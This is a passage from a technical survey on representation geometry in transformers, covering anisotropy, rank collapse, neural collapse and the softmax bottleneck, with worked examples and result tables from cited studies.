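Attention still makes tokens more alike in working models, as in the two-token example, but its net effect per layer is small and partly offset. Súkeník and colleagues analysed a single attention step with its skip connection and normalization, without assuming random weights. They derived one condition under which denser attention makes tokens more alike and another under which it makes them less alike, then checked both in four trained language models, including LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. About half the heads met the condition for more similarity, and only a few met the condition for less. In LLaMA3-8B, the value weights lowered the similarity between tokens, and the attention weights raised it by slightly more.

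Strong alignment can nonetheless appear in complete transformers. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained GPT-2 Medium, with its skip connections and feed-forward layers, on Wikipedia text and plotted the cosine similarities between tokens in several layers. The most common value in each layer was 1.0. They call this partial rank collapse because many of the tokens, but not all, formed an aligned group.

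The same model had a perplexity of 20.9, so it had learned to predict text. When Masumura and Taki replaced its attention with a version that carries attention scores from layer to layer, the peak at 1.0 disappeared and perplexity improved to 19.6. This suggests that alignment harms prediction, but the replacement also changed the weighting of the skip connection, so the lower alignment may be a by-product of whatever improved perplexity. They also didn't subtract the mean vector before computing cosines, so a large component shared across the vectors could produce the peak by itself.

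For a trained model with its skip connections intact, the theory identifies a pressure towards similarity and the parts of the network that resist it. It does not give a threshold above which similarity becomes harmful, and the GPT-2 result shows that a working model can come close to what looks like maximal similarity. The theory also follows token vectors only through the layers of a single pass. A loop in generated text develops over many passes, each starting from a sequence the model has just extended, so no theorem about depth alone describes it.

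## Anisotropy in trained models

Most trained transformers, including ones that work well, are anisotropic in at least some layers. In 2019 researchers began to describe this as a defect, and they have since disagreed about its cause and whether it does harm. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two sets of vectors. Some studies measure the embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token, while others measure hidden states.

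### How anisotropy came to be seen as a defect

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a standard English–German translation transformer and plotted its embeddings. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and nearly every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word vectors, were spread around the origin. The transformer used weight tying, which means that one matrix serves as both the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. Gao and colleagues therefore thought that crowded vectors would both represent the input poorly and make it harder to separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

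Their explanation starts from how training updates this matrix. Suppose the hidden state is $h$, the correct next token is $t$, and the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$. Considering only the matrix's role in the output, a step of plain gradient descent moves the vector of token $i$ in proportion to

$$(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state and every other vector moves away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so training pushes it away from nearly every hidden state it meets.

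These pushes can add up to one common direction. Suppose the only hidden states are (1,1) and (1,−1). A token that is never correct gets pushed along (−1,−1) and (−1,1), whose sum points along (−1,0). All such tokens drift that way, whatever they mean. If a third hidden state, (−2,0), occurs equally often and the token's probability is the same in all three cases, the pushes cancel. Gao and colleagues proved more generally that a direction leading away from every hidden state exists exactly when the smallest convex region containing the hidden states excludes the origin. They also showed that layer normalization almost always creates this condition, because its learned shift places the hidden states on a plane that does not pass through the origin.

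As a remedy, they added the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the training loss. Translation quality rose from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. In a language model built on an LSTM, an older recurrent design without self-attention, perplexity fell from 65.8 to 64.1. These gains fit the idea that the cone does harm, although a penalty on the weights can also help a model in other ways. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty.

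Ethayarajh found a similar pattern in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and the recurrent model ELMo. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. Across the three models, only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, showed no anisotropy.

The same measurements give a reason to doubt that the cone is a fault. After subtracting the random-pair baseline, Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's last layer gave a word almost completely different vectors in different contexts. The layer that looked most collapsed by raw cosine similarity was therefore also the most sensitive to context. The idea that the cone is a defect spread anyway, and *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed degenerate model output to anisotropic token vectors.

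### Token frequencies and the optimizer

The rare-token explanation is incomplete because it cannot account for a shift of the whole vocabulary away from the origin under plain gradient descent. The predicted probabilities sum to one, so at every training step the pushes on the wrong tokens exactly balance the pull on the correct one. The mean embedding therefore stays fixed, although the embeddings of rare tokens can still drift together.

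Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) argue in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the Adam optimizer breaks this balance. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. They measured this average for individual tokens and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, so a token that is a hundred times rarer gets a step about ten times larger for the same gradient. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and two rare tokens have 0.3 each, the unscaled updates are $+0.6h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.3h$, which sum to zero. If Adam multiplies the two rare updates by ten, the sum becomes $-5.4h$, and the mean embedding moves away from the hidden state.

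Their modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, restores the balance by using the vocabulary-wide average of these squared gradients for every token. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the mean embedding was 82 per cent as long as a typical embedding under ordinary Adam and 3 per cent as long under Coupled Adam. If all embeddings had equal length, those figures would correspond to average cosines of about 0.67 and 0.001. The experiment changed only how the optimizer treats the embeddings, so it is good evidence that this treatment is a cause of their alignment. It doesn't show why hidden states in the middle of a network align.

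Frequency also affects how much embeddings move during training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its own average position across later training checkpoints. In two families of language models, Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The correlation was −0.2 in the smaller of two EuroBERT models and 0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced multilingual data and its training task, filling in masked words, may explain the difference. The stronger correlation supports only part of the rare-token account, because it shows that rare tokens move more but not that they move in the same direction.

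### Self-attention as a cause

If rare tokens were the whole explanation, models that read single characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic, because their vocabularies contain few rare items. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* tests this on Wikipedia text. All the character-aware models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those working only with characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the others. Anisotropy also appeared in three speech models, where every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most convolutional image models, which combine neighbouring pixels instead of using attention, were close to isotropic.

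The paper then examines attention, starting with one untrained transformer block initialized like BERT. With the same vector added to all its inputs, the block produced outputs slightly more alike than the inputs at every strength of the added vector. A stronger vector made attention sharper, meaning that each token's attention was concentrated on fewer others. The paper also tracks queries and keys through the training checkpoints of a BERT model. While attention sharpened, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or in opposite directions in almost all attention heads.

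A little algebra suggests why the two could be connected. Write a query as $\bar q + q'$ and a key as $\bar k + k'$, where the barred terms are averages and the others are specific to a token. Their match score is

$$\bar q\cdot\bar k + q'\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k' + q'\cdot k'.$$

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they don't affect how attention is distributed. The third term differs between keys and grows with the average query. A strong shared component in the queries can therefore make every token attend mostly to the same few keys, as in the attention sinks described earlier. On this reading, anisotropy would be a by-product of a useful attention pattern.

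The evidence that attention causes anisotropy is only correlational, however, as the paper acknowledges, and it does not rule out sharp attention without anisotropy. The word "inherent" is also too strong. One of the paper's own image transformers, MiT, appeared isotropic. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found that the large Pythia language models also have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training had tuned their final layer normalization towards isotropy. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute this to the absence of weight tying in Pythia. That would fit the optimizer account, in which the output side of the matrix produces the shift.

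The Pythia result also shows how much measurements of anisotropy depend on where in the model they are taken. A final normalization with a learned shift can cancel a component that all hidden states share, so a model could look strongly anisotropic just before that step and isotropic just after it. Such a model would contradict the claim that transformers always end up anisotropic, but attention could still have made its hidden states more alike before the final normalization.

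### Outlier dimensions and clusters

As in the earlier four-vector example, a single large coordinate can produce a high average cosine, even among hundreds of others. Suppose hidden states have 768 coordinates, and 767 of them are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average cosine between two such vectors is zero. If the last coordinate is 30 in every vector, the average becomes

$$\frac{30^2}{767 + 30^2} \approx 0.54.$$

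Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate the similarity measure in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Rescaling each coordinate to the same mean and spread removed the distortion.

Cai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that clusters can make hidden states look anisotropic overall. If the hidden states form several separate groups, most of the variance lies along the few directions that separate them. The vectors within each group can still spread evenly around the group's centre. The clusters give the set structure that a perfectly even cloud lacks. Bernas and colleagues likewise note that full isotropy is not always compatible with clusters that a linear classifier can separate.

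Unlike the explanations about frequency or attention, these two concern what an anisotropy score measures rather than what training does. Several of the explanations could be true of the same model. For example, Adam could shift its embeddings, attention could favour a shared component in its hidden states, and a few large coordinates could account for most of that component.

### Why a shared component need not harm predictions

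The original worry was that a narrow cone makes tokens harder to tell apart. For a simple shift of the unembedding matrix, this is false. Suppose that each row is $m + d_i$, where $m$ is the same for all tokens. The score of token $i$ is then

$$(m+d_i)\cdot h = m\cdot h + d_i\cdot h.$$

The term $m\cdot h$ changes all scores equally, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every output row therefore doesn't change the predictions for a given $h$, even though it can bring the average cosine close to 1. In a model with weight tying, the shift also changes the input embeddings, which can change $h$ and therefore the predictions.

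A component shared by the hidden states adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the context. If $h = \mu + h'$, where $\mu$ is the shared component, the amount added for token $i$ is $e_i\cdot\mu$, where $e_i$ is that token's row in the output embedding matrix. A model could use this to favour common tokens in every context. Only $h'$ differs between contexts. Where layer normalization holds vectors to a fixed length, a large $\mu$ can shrink these differences, although the learned weights that follow may amplify them again.

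Methods that compare vectors by cosine are more vulnerable to anisotropy, since a shared component raises every similarity score. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the cosines between embeddings correlated with human ratings of word similarity at 0.05 under ordinary Adam and 0.57 under Coupled Adam. Anisotropy that does not harm the language model itself could therefore degrade a search engine that ranks documents by raw cosine.

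### What happens when researchers reduce anisotropy

In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments, the model's predictions depended little on the shift. The table gives the length of the mean embedding as a share of the average embedding length, the loss on held-out text, and the average accuracy on standard language tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary Adam and the second for Coupled Adam.

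| Parameters and training tokens | Relative length of mean | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6 → 35.0 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5 → 39.2 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2 → 39.6 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1 → 44.1 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6 → 44.7 |
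| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0 → 49.2 |

The shift nearly disappeared in most cases, but performance changed by small amounts in both directions. The two larger models did slightly worse with shorter training and very slightly better with four times as much data. Each large configuration had only one run, so differences of 0.002 in loss mean little. The small models benefited consistently at 20 billion tokens, where each figure is an average of three runs. That benefit could come from the more even learning rates rather than the geometry.

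Another of their results is weaker evidence that anisotropy is harmless than it looks. They varied the learning rate of the embeddings 32-fold under Coupled Adam. A widely used isotropy score, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread, fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. But this score depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their directions. The embeddings had mainly grown longer rather than forming a narrow cone, since the relative length of their mean never exceeded 0.06.

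Correcting the hidden states of trained models has also had mixed results. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested several methods for making these vectors more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) applied various transformations to text vectors and then grouped the texts by similarity. Changes in isotropy had only a limited effect on the quality of the groups. For methods based on straight-line distance, this is partly because subtracting the same mean from two vectors leaves the distance between them unchanged.

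The best recent evidence for harm comes from translation. Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*, trained transformers on 34 million English–German sentence pairs with a penalty that spreads vectors apart. The penalty projects the vectors onto randomly chosen circles and measures how far they are from even spacing around each one. They applied it either to the embeddings of the output language, sampling from the rarer half of the vocabulary, or to the decoder's final hidden states. The BLEU scores for their larger model were:

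| Direction and test set | No penalty | Penalty on embeddings | Penalty on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2018 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 41.6 |
| English to German, 2019 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
| German to English, 2018 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| German to English, 2019 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.0 |

They also trained a smaller model and added Romanian-to-English translation. Across all twelve comparisons, the penalty on embeddings raised BLEU in nine and lowered it in two. The penalty on the decoder's hidden states, which had shown no clear sign of collapse, lowered BLEU in nine and raised it in two. The effect of spreading vectors apart therefore depended largely on whether the penalty applied to embeddings or hidden states.

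The gains on embeddings came largely from rare tokens. Without the penalty, the English–German model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero for tokens that occurred fewer than 100 times. With the penalty, the model produced some of them correctly. If two rare tokens have almost the same embedding, they get almost the same score in every context, so the model has little basis for choosing between them. The average cosine over the whole vocabulary can be high because of this problem or because all the embeddings share a harmless common shift.

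In the German-to-English model, the penalty that spread out the embeddings made the decoder's hidden states more alike by every measure Tokarchuk and colleagues used, while translation quality barely changed. A monitor that tracked only those hidden states would have wrongly flagged the model as degraded.

Tokarchuk and colleagues also saw complete collapse, in a translation model trained to output a vector close to the embedding of the correct token. The loss was one minus the cosine between the two vectors, so the model could reach a perfect loss by giving all tokens the same embedding. It did so. The average cosine between embeddings rose to 1, and BLEU was 0.0. The same design reached a BLEU of 33.2 with the penalty and 33.9 with fixed random embeddings. In this case homogenization was the failure. The loss alone would have been misleading, but any translation the model produced would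 have revealed the problem.

### One reading compared with a change over time

High anisotropy in a single model is weak evidence of a fault because healthy models often have it. GPT-2's average cosine similarity was 0.6 at one layer and nearly 1 at a later one, which would exceed almost any warning threshold. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, since weight tying, the optimizer, the choice of layer and a few large coordinates can each change the score without a matching change in performance.

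Following one model through training removes many of these differences. If researchers use the same texts, layer and formula at every checkpoint, a sudden rise in measured anisotropy must come from a change in the model. But they still need to know what healthy training looks like. In the BERT checkpoints described above, average queries and keys became more aligned during ordinary training, so treating any increase in alignment as a fault would have flagged a normal run.

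Anisotropy can rise when a model's performance improves as well as when it worsens. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama language model after different kinds of additional training. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly sampled words and tested how well small classifiers could read word meanings from the last layer. Training the model to attend to later as well as earlier words raised anisotropy in every layer and usually worsened the test results. Adding supervised contrastive learning, which pulls related texts together and pushes others apart, gave the highest anisotropy but generally the best results. Unsupervised contrastive learning reduced anisotropy and also tended to improve results.

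Tracking the raw and centred measures together would be more informative. If the average raw cosine rises while the centred vectors keep the same spread and effective rank, the model has probably just added a shared component. If the centred vectors also move closer together or span fewer directions, the differences between inputs are disappearing, which is a reason to test whether the model's performance still depends on them.

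## Neural collapse in classifiers and language models

In image classifiers, neural collapse, a contraction of the network's representations, usually comes with better accuracy on new photographs. Whether contraction is a warning sign therefore depends on which differences between inputs the network has discarded.

### Four properties of a collapsed classifier

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets. With $C$ classes, the last layer moved towards a state with four properties:

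1. The vectors of each class converge on their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that $C$ vectors can share. Its cosine is $-1/(C-1)$. Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron.
3. The classifier's weight rows, which play the role of an unembedding matrix, come to point in the same directions as the class means.
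4. The network's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

They also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the final weights are optimal for the collapsed vectors.

In this state, the $C$ class means spread evenly over $C-1$ directions. A fully collapsed ten-class network therefore has an effective rank and a participation ratio of exactly 9 after centring, even if its last layer has 512 dimensions. A monitor that treats low rank as a warning sign would flag this network even though its training had succeeded.

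The average centred cosine cannot show whether the angles between vectors are equal. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that $K$ equally long vectors that sum to zero always have an average pairwise cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. This is why the four vectors in the earlier example averaged −1/3 after centring. Papyan and colleagues instead measured how much the cosines vary between pairs. This variation is zero only when all the angles are equal.

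### The ratio of within-class to between-class variation

Researchers usually measure the first property by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simple version:

$$\frac{\text{average of } \|h-\mu_c\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mu_c-\mu\|^2},$$

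where $h$ is a last-layer vector, $\mu_c$ its class mean and $\mu$ the average of the class means.

Suppose class A has the vectors (6,0), (4,0), (5,1) and (5,−1), and class B has (−6,0), (−4,0), (−5,1) and (−5,−1). Every vector is at distance 1 from its class mean, and each class mean is at distance 5 from the centre. The ratio of the squared distances is 1/25, or 0.04. If training pulls every vector to a distance of 0.1 from its class mean and the means don't move, the ratio falls to 0.0004.

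The ratio also falls to 0.0004 if the vectors stay at a distance of 1 from their class means while the means move out to (50,0) and (−50,0), so a lower ratio doesn't prove that the vectors of a class have moved closer together. If the whole set shrinks by a common factor, the ratio stays at 0.04. The value also depends on the formula. Papyan and colleagues count only variation along the directions that separate the class means and divide by the number of classes, which gives 0.01 for the original eight vectors.

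Real networks differ widely on this measure. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio in Papyan and colleagues' experiments was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* also argues that measurements of real networks do not support full collapse.

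### Why successful training contracts each class

A classifier that makes no training errors can still reduce its loss by giving the correct classes higher probabilities. The loss on an image depends only on its last-layer vector, its label and the final weights. If the earlier layers can map any image to any vector, and a penalty limits the length of the vectors, each label has one best vector, and every image with that label should map to it. Theorists call this simplified view of the earlier layers the unconstrained features model and have proved that it produces neural collapse in many settings.

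This argument applies even when the labels are meaningless. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) randomly split each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two. The network's vectors first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes. After training accuracy reached 100 per cent, they collapsed into twenty clusters that followed the random labels, which no network could predict for new images. Contraction on training data therefore shows that a network has fitted its labels, but does not show that it has learned anything useful about new images.

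Papyan and colleagues found that contraction usually accompanied better performance. Between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21. But it fell in two of the three ImageNet networks, from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent in one and from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent in the other. The networks changed in many other ways during the extra training, so the comparison cannot show that collapse caused the gains.

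### New images and new tasks

Hui and colleagues tested whether the collapse extends to images not used in training. They trained three types of network on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. Within-class variation on the test images remained substantial in every case, even where it had nearly vanished on the training images.

They then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, variation fell on the test set but rose on the training set, so the networks that had collapsed most on their training data generalized worst. This pattern may partly reflect when training stopped, because Hui and colleagues expect training variation to reach zero for any number of images if training continues indefinitely.

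Collapse can also make a network worse at learning a new task. Hui and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even digits and another to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They saved checkpoints during training, then retrained each one to recognize the individual digits or the eight kinds of animal and object. Checkpoints that had collapsed more on the first task reached lower accuracy on the second.

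The reason is clearest in an extreme case, where a network maps ten classes of image to two points. A classifier that sees only those points can give at most two different answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent if the classes are equally common. But this limit assumes perfect collapse on new images, which Hui and colleagues' own measurements rule out.

Yang and colleagues showed that an apparently collapsed network can retain a lot of information. They merged the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it met the usual criteria for neural collapse. Perfect collapse would have limited accuracy on the original ten classes to 50 per cent. But each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones, which a clustering algorithm found without the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the resulting clusters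 reached 93 per cent accuracy on test images, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels.

The two findings are compatible because small differences can survive collapse but still be hard to use when a new task has few examples. A low ratio therefore shows only that the differences within a class have become relatively small.

Neural collapse can also remove similarities between classes. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which an input such as "dark red, small circle" had the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes made eight labels. Early in training, the representations of red circles were closer to those of red squares than to those of blue squares. After thousands of passes through the data, the representations of the eight labels were nearly equidistant.

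Rank would be a misleading measure of this change. In the idealized early arrangement, the labels span four directions, one for colour and three for shape. In the final arrangement they span seven, so rank would rise even though the network had lost the structure that grouped red things together.

### Why language models differ

Predicting the next token is also classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Each hidden state belongs to the class of the token that comes next. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse.

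They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The symmetrical arrangement of class means would need 29,232 dimensions, but their widest model had 1,024. Token frequencies were also very unequal, and language models are usually trained for only a few passes over their data, so they do not approach zero training error.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a context can have several valid continuations. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three-quarters of those. The model computes one hidden state for this opening, but that state belongs to the comma class in some stories and to another class in the rest, so it cannot lie exactly on both class means unless they coincide. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, as Zhao and colleagues note, but similar contexts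 with different continuations create much the same problem.

### What *Linguistic Collapse* measured

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. With larger models and longer training, representations varied less within each class, class means were more evenly spread, and predictions agreed more closely with the nearest-mean rule. All three changes were associated with lower validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. However, the class means did not become aligned with the unembedding rows.

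Larger models tend to have lower loss for many reasons, so Wu and Papyan also compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data. The table shows how much of the variation in validation loss each measure could account for.

| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variation | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.487 |
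| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread of class means | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means with unembedding rows | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniformity of that alignment across tokens | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Within-class variation was one of the weaker predictors of the loss. Its p-value was barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and with seven measures tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. The spread of the class means predicted the loss much better.

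Another problem with the trend in model size is that part of the apparent contraction may be a change of scale. For each pair of tokens, Wu and Papyan divide within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between the class means, not by the square. If every vector in a model doubles in length, the ordinary ratio stays the same but theirs falls to a quarter. They also report that class means grow longer in wider models.

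Abrahao found this artefact in an earlier version of his own work. On a measure of the same form, the largest Pythia model had appeared to improve 145-fold on the smallest, but a factor of 64 came from the difference in width. With the ordinary ratio, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

### The argument that full collapse is impossible

Abrahao argues that the remaining variation in language models stores information and is not unfinished collapse. He measured hidden states near the output of 14 models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after grouping tokens into ten categories. Except in GPT-2 XL, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, 4 to 13 per cent was between tokens of the same category, and 4 to 12 per cent was between categories. These shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

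His theoretical argument starts with a category of two tokens, such as "his" and "her". Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives "his" when one of the two must come next. It depends on the hidden state only through $u\cdot h$, where $u$ is the difference between the two unembedding rows. If $q$ changes with the context, $h$ must change too. Abrahao proves that

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I,$$

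where $D$ is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, $\bar q$ is the average of $q$, $R$ is an upper limit on the length of $u$, and $I$ measures how much the context tells the model about which token to choose.

For example, if $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is about 0.37 nats. The variance must then be at least $1.47/R^2$, which is 1.47 when $R=1$ but only 0.0147 when $R=10$. The theorem rules out exact collapse within the category, but the hidden states can still be very close together if the unembedding weights are large.

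The proof in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* is weaker than the title suggests. For categories of more than two tokens, the result is a conjecture, and Abrahao expects the bound to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens. The theorem also concerns categories rather than single tokens, so it would allow every context followed by "his" to share one vector, as long as contexts followed by "her" had a different one. A better argument against that kind of collapse is that the same context can be followed by different tokens.

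The measurements support the information account, but only for part of the variance. Abrahao compared categories in four models and found that the spread between token means was larger in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, and between 0.58 and 0.85 in those with more than ten categories. The variation between contexts with the same next token, which is by far the largest share of the variance, showed no such relationship. This variation may contain information about other aspects of the prediction, but the test doesn't establish that.

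### A case where more collapse went with less bias

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, compared BERT with three versions trained to reduce gender bias. For 425 gendered words, they measured how well each word's class mean aligned with its output weights, then took the standard deviation across words. The standard deviation fell in all three debiased models, for example from 0.096 to 0.070 in Mabel. Within-class variation fell in Mabel but rose in the other two, so the debiased models are "more collapsed" mainly in that their alignment is more uniform across words.

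Xu and colleagues then added this standard deviation to the training loss of each debiasing method. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion, and the ideal score is 50. The three models' scores fell from 56.9 to 55.4, from 57.3 to 56.4 and from 58.3 to 57.9. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations correctly. Mabel's performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank from 23.7 to 16.9 points on the sentence type where the gap was larger. Most scores on general language tasks changed little.

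This is better evidence than a correlation because Xu and colleagues changed the geometry and bias fell. But their loss term rewards equal alignment, not strong alignment, so it would be zero even if every word were equally badly aligned. The experiment supports treating gendered words more uniformly, but it provides little evidence on whether contracting their hidden states would help.

### When contraction means learning

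In a classifier, contraction is a good sign when vectors from new images move towards the correct class means and those means stay apart. However, Hui and colleagues point out that lower variation on test images is almost a by-product of better test accuracy, since widely scattered vectors would make decisions unreliable. The ratio may therefore add little information beyond accuracy.

Contraction becomes a loss of information when it removes differences that a later task needs. That point depends on the task, so no fixed value of the ratio marks it. For example, a digit classifier can safely discard the handwriting style that another network would need to identify the writer. Training a small classifier on the hidden states can directly test whether the relevant difference is still recoverable.

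For language models, the equivalent danger is that contexts needing different continuations get the same final hidden state. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities across those contexts would reveal this without measuring geometry. A geometric measure could still give an earlier warning if hidden states began to converge in the middle layers, or converged gradually over training, before the predictions changed.

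## Controlled pre-training experiments on rank and performance

Small language models in the Pythia family got worse late in training, and the singular values of their unembedding matrices changed abruptly at about the same time. If low rank caused the decline, developers would have a reason to track rank during pre-training. But the training settings could have caused both changes, and results from one family of models trained in one way can't rule that out.

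### Late-training decline in Pythia

Pythia's developers trained models of many sizes on the same 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and released checkpoints from throughout training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of these checkpoints on text from the Pile. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose, which they call saturation. Between the 160-million-parameter model's best and final checkpoints, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent, and its perplexity on Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, rose from 24.6 to 32.9.

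The decline appeared in more than one run. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest models with different random seeds. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of the 143,000 training steps at every size except 410 million parameters.

Godey and colleagues found two geometric changes around the same point. The average cosine similarity of last-layer hidden states rose abruptly in models with 160 million parameters or fewer. In the unembedding matrices of these models, the singular values had slowly become more equal, until they suddenly concentrated on one large value. The paper measures this by the divergence $D$ of the $n$ normalized singular values from a uniform distribution, which has a simple relation to effective rank:

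$$D = \log n - H, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = e^{H} = n\,e^{-D},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the normalized values. Effective rank therefore climbed for much of training and then crashed. A monitor waiting for a slow decline would have seen an improvement right up to the failure.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured different weights in *Tending Towards Stability*, which is often cited for the same link. They studied the matrices that produce the output of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and tested whether the layers that settled early in training also kept a high effective rank in these weights. The correlation between these two yes-or-no properties was 1.00 for attention and 0.63 for feed-forward parts in the 70-million-parameter model, and 0.73 and 0.11 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They describe the relationship as purely correlational.

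Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* also went wrong, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Statistics of their weights, including the spread of the singular values, diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy did. These statistics may be of limited use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed about the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy. The variance of the singular values first rose and then fell sharply as accuracy dropped, whereas in the small models the values first became more equal and then less so.

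### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues attributed saturation to the softmax bottleneck, a limit that arises because a model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a hidden state with far fewer dimensions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) had already described this limit for recurrent language models.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$ and three tokens, A, B and C, have output weights 2, 1 and 0. Their scores are $2h$, $h$ and 0, so A is $e^h$ times as likely as B, and B is $e^h$ times as likely as C. These two ratios are equal in every context. If A should be ten times as likely as B but B only twice as likely as C, no value of $h$ gives the right probabilities.

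A language model's next-token scores for all contexts form a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. This matrix is the product of the hidden states and the unembedding matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension $d$. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above $d+1$, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good its other layers are.

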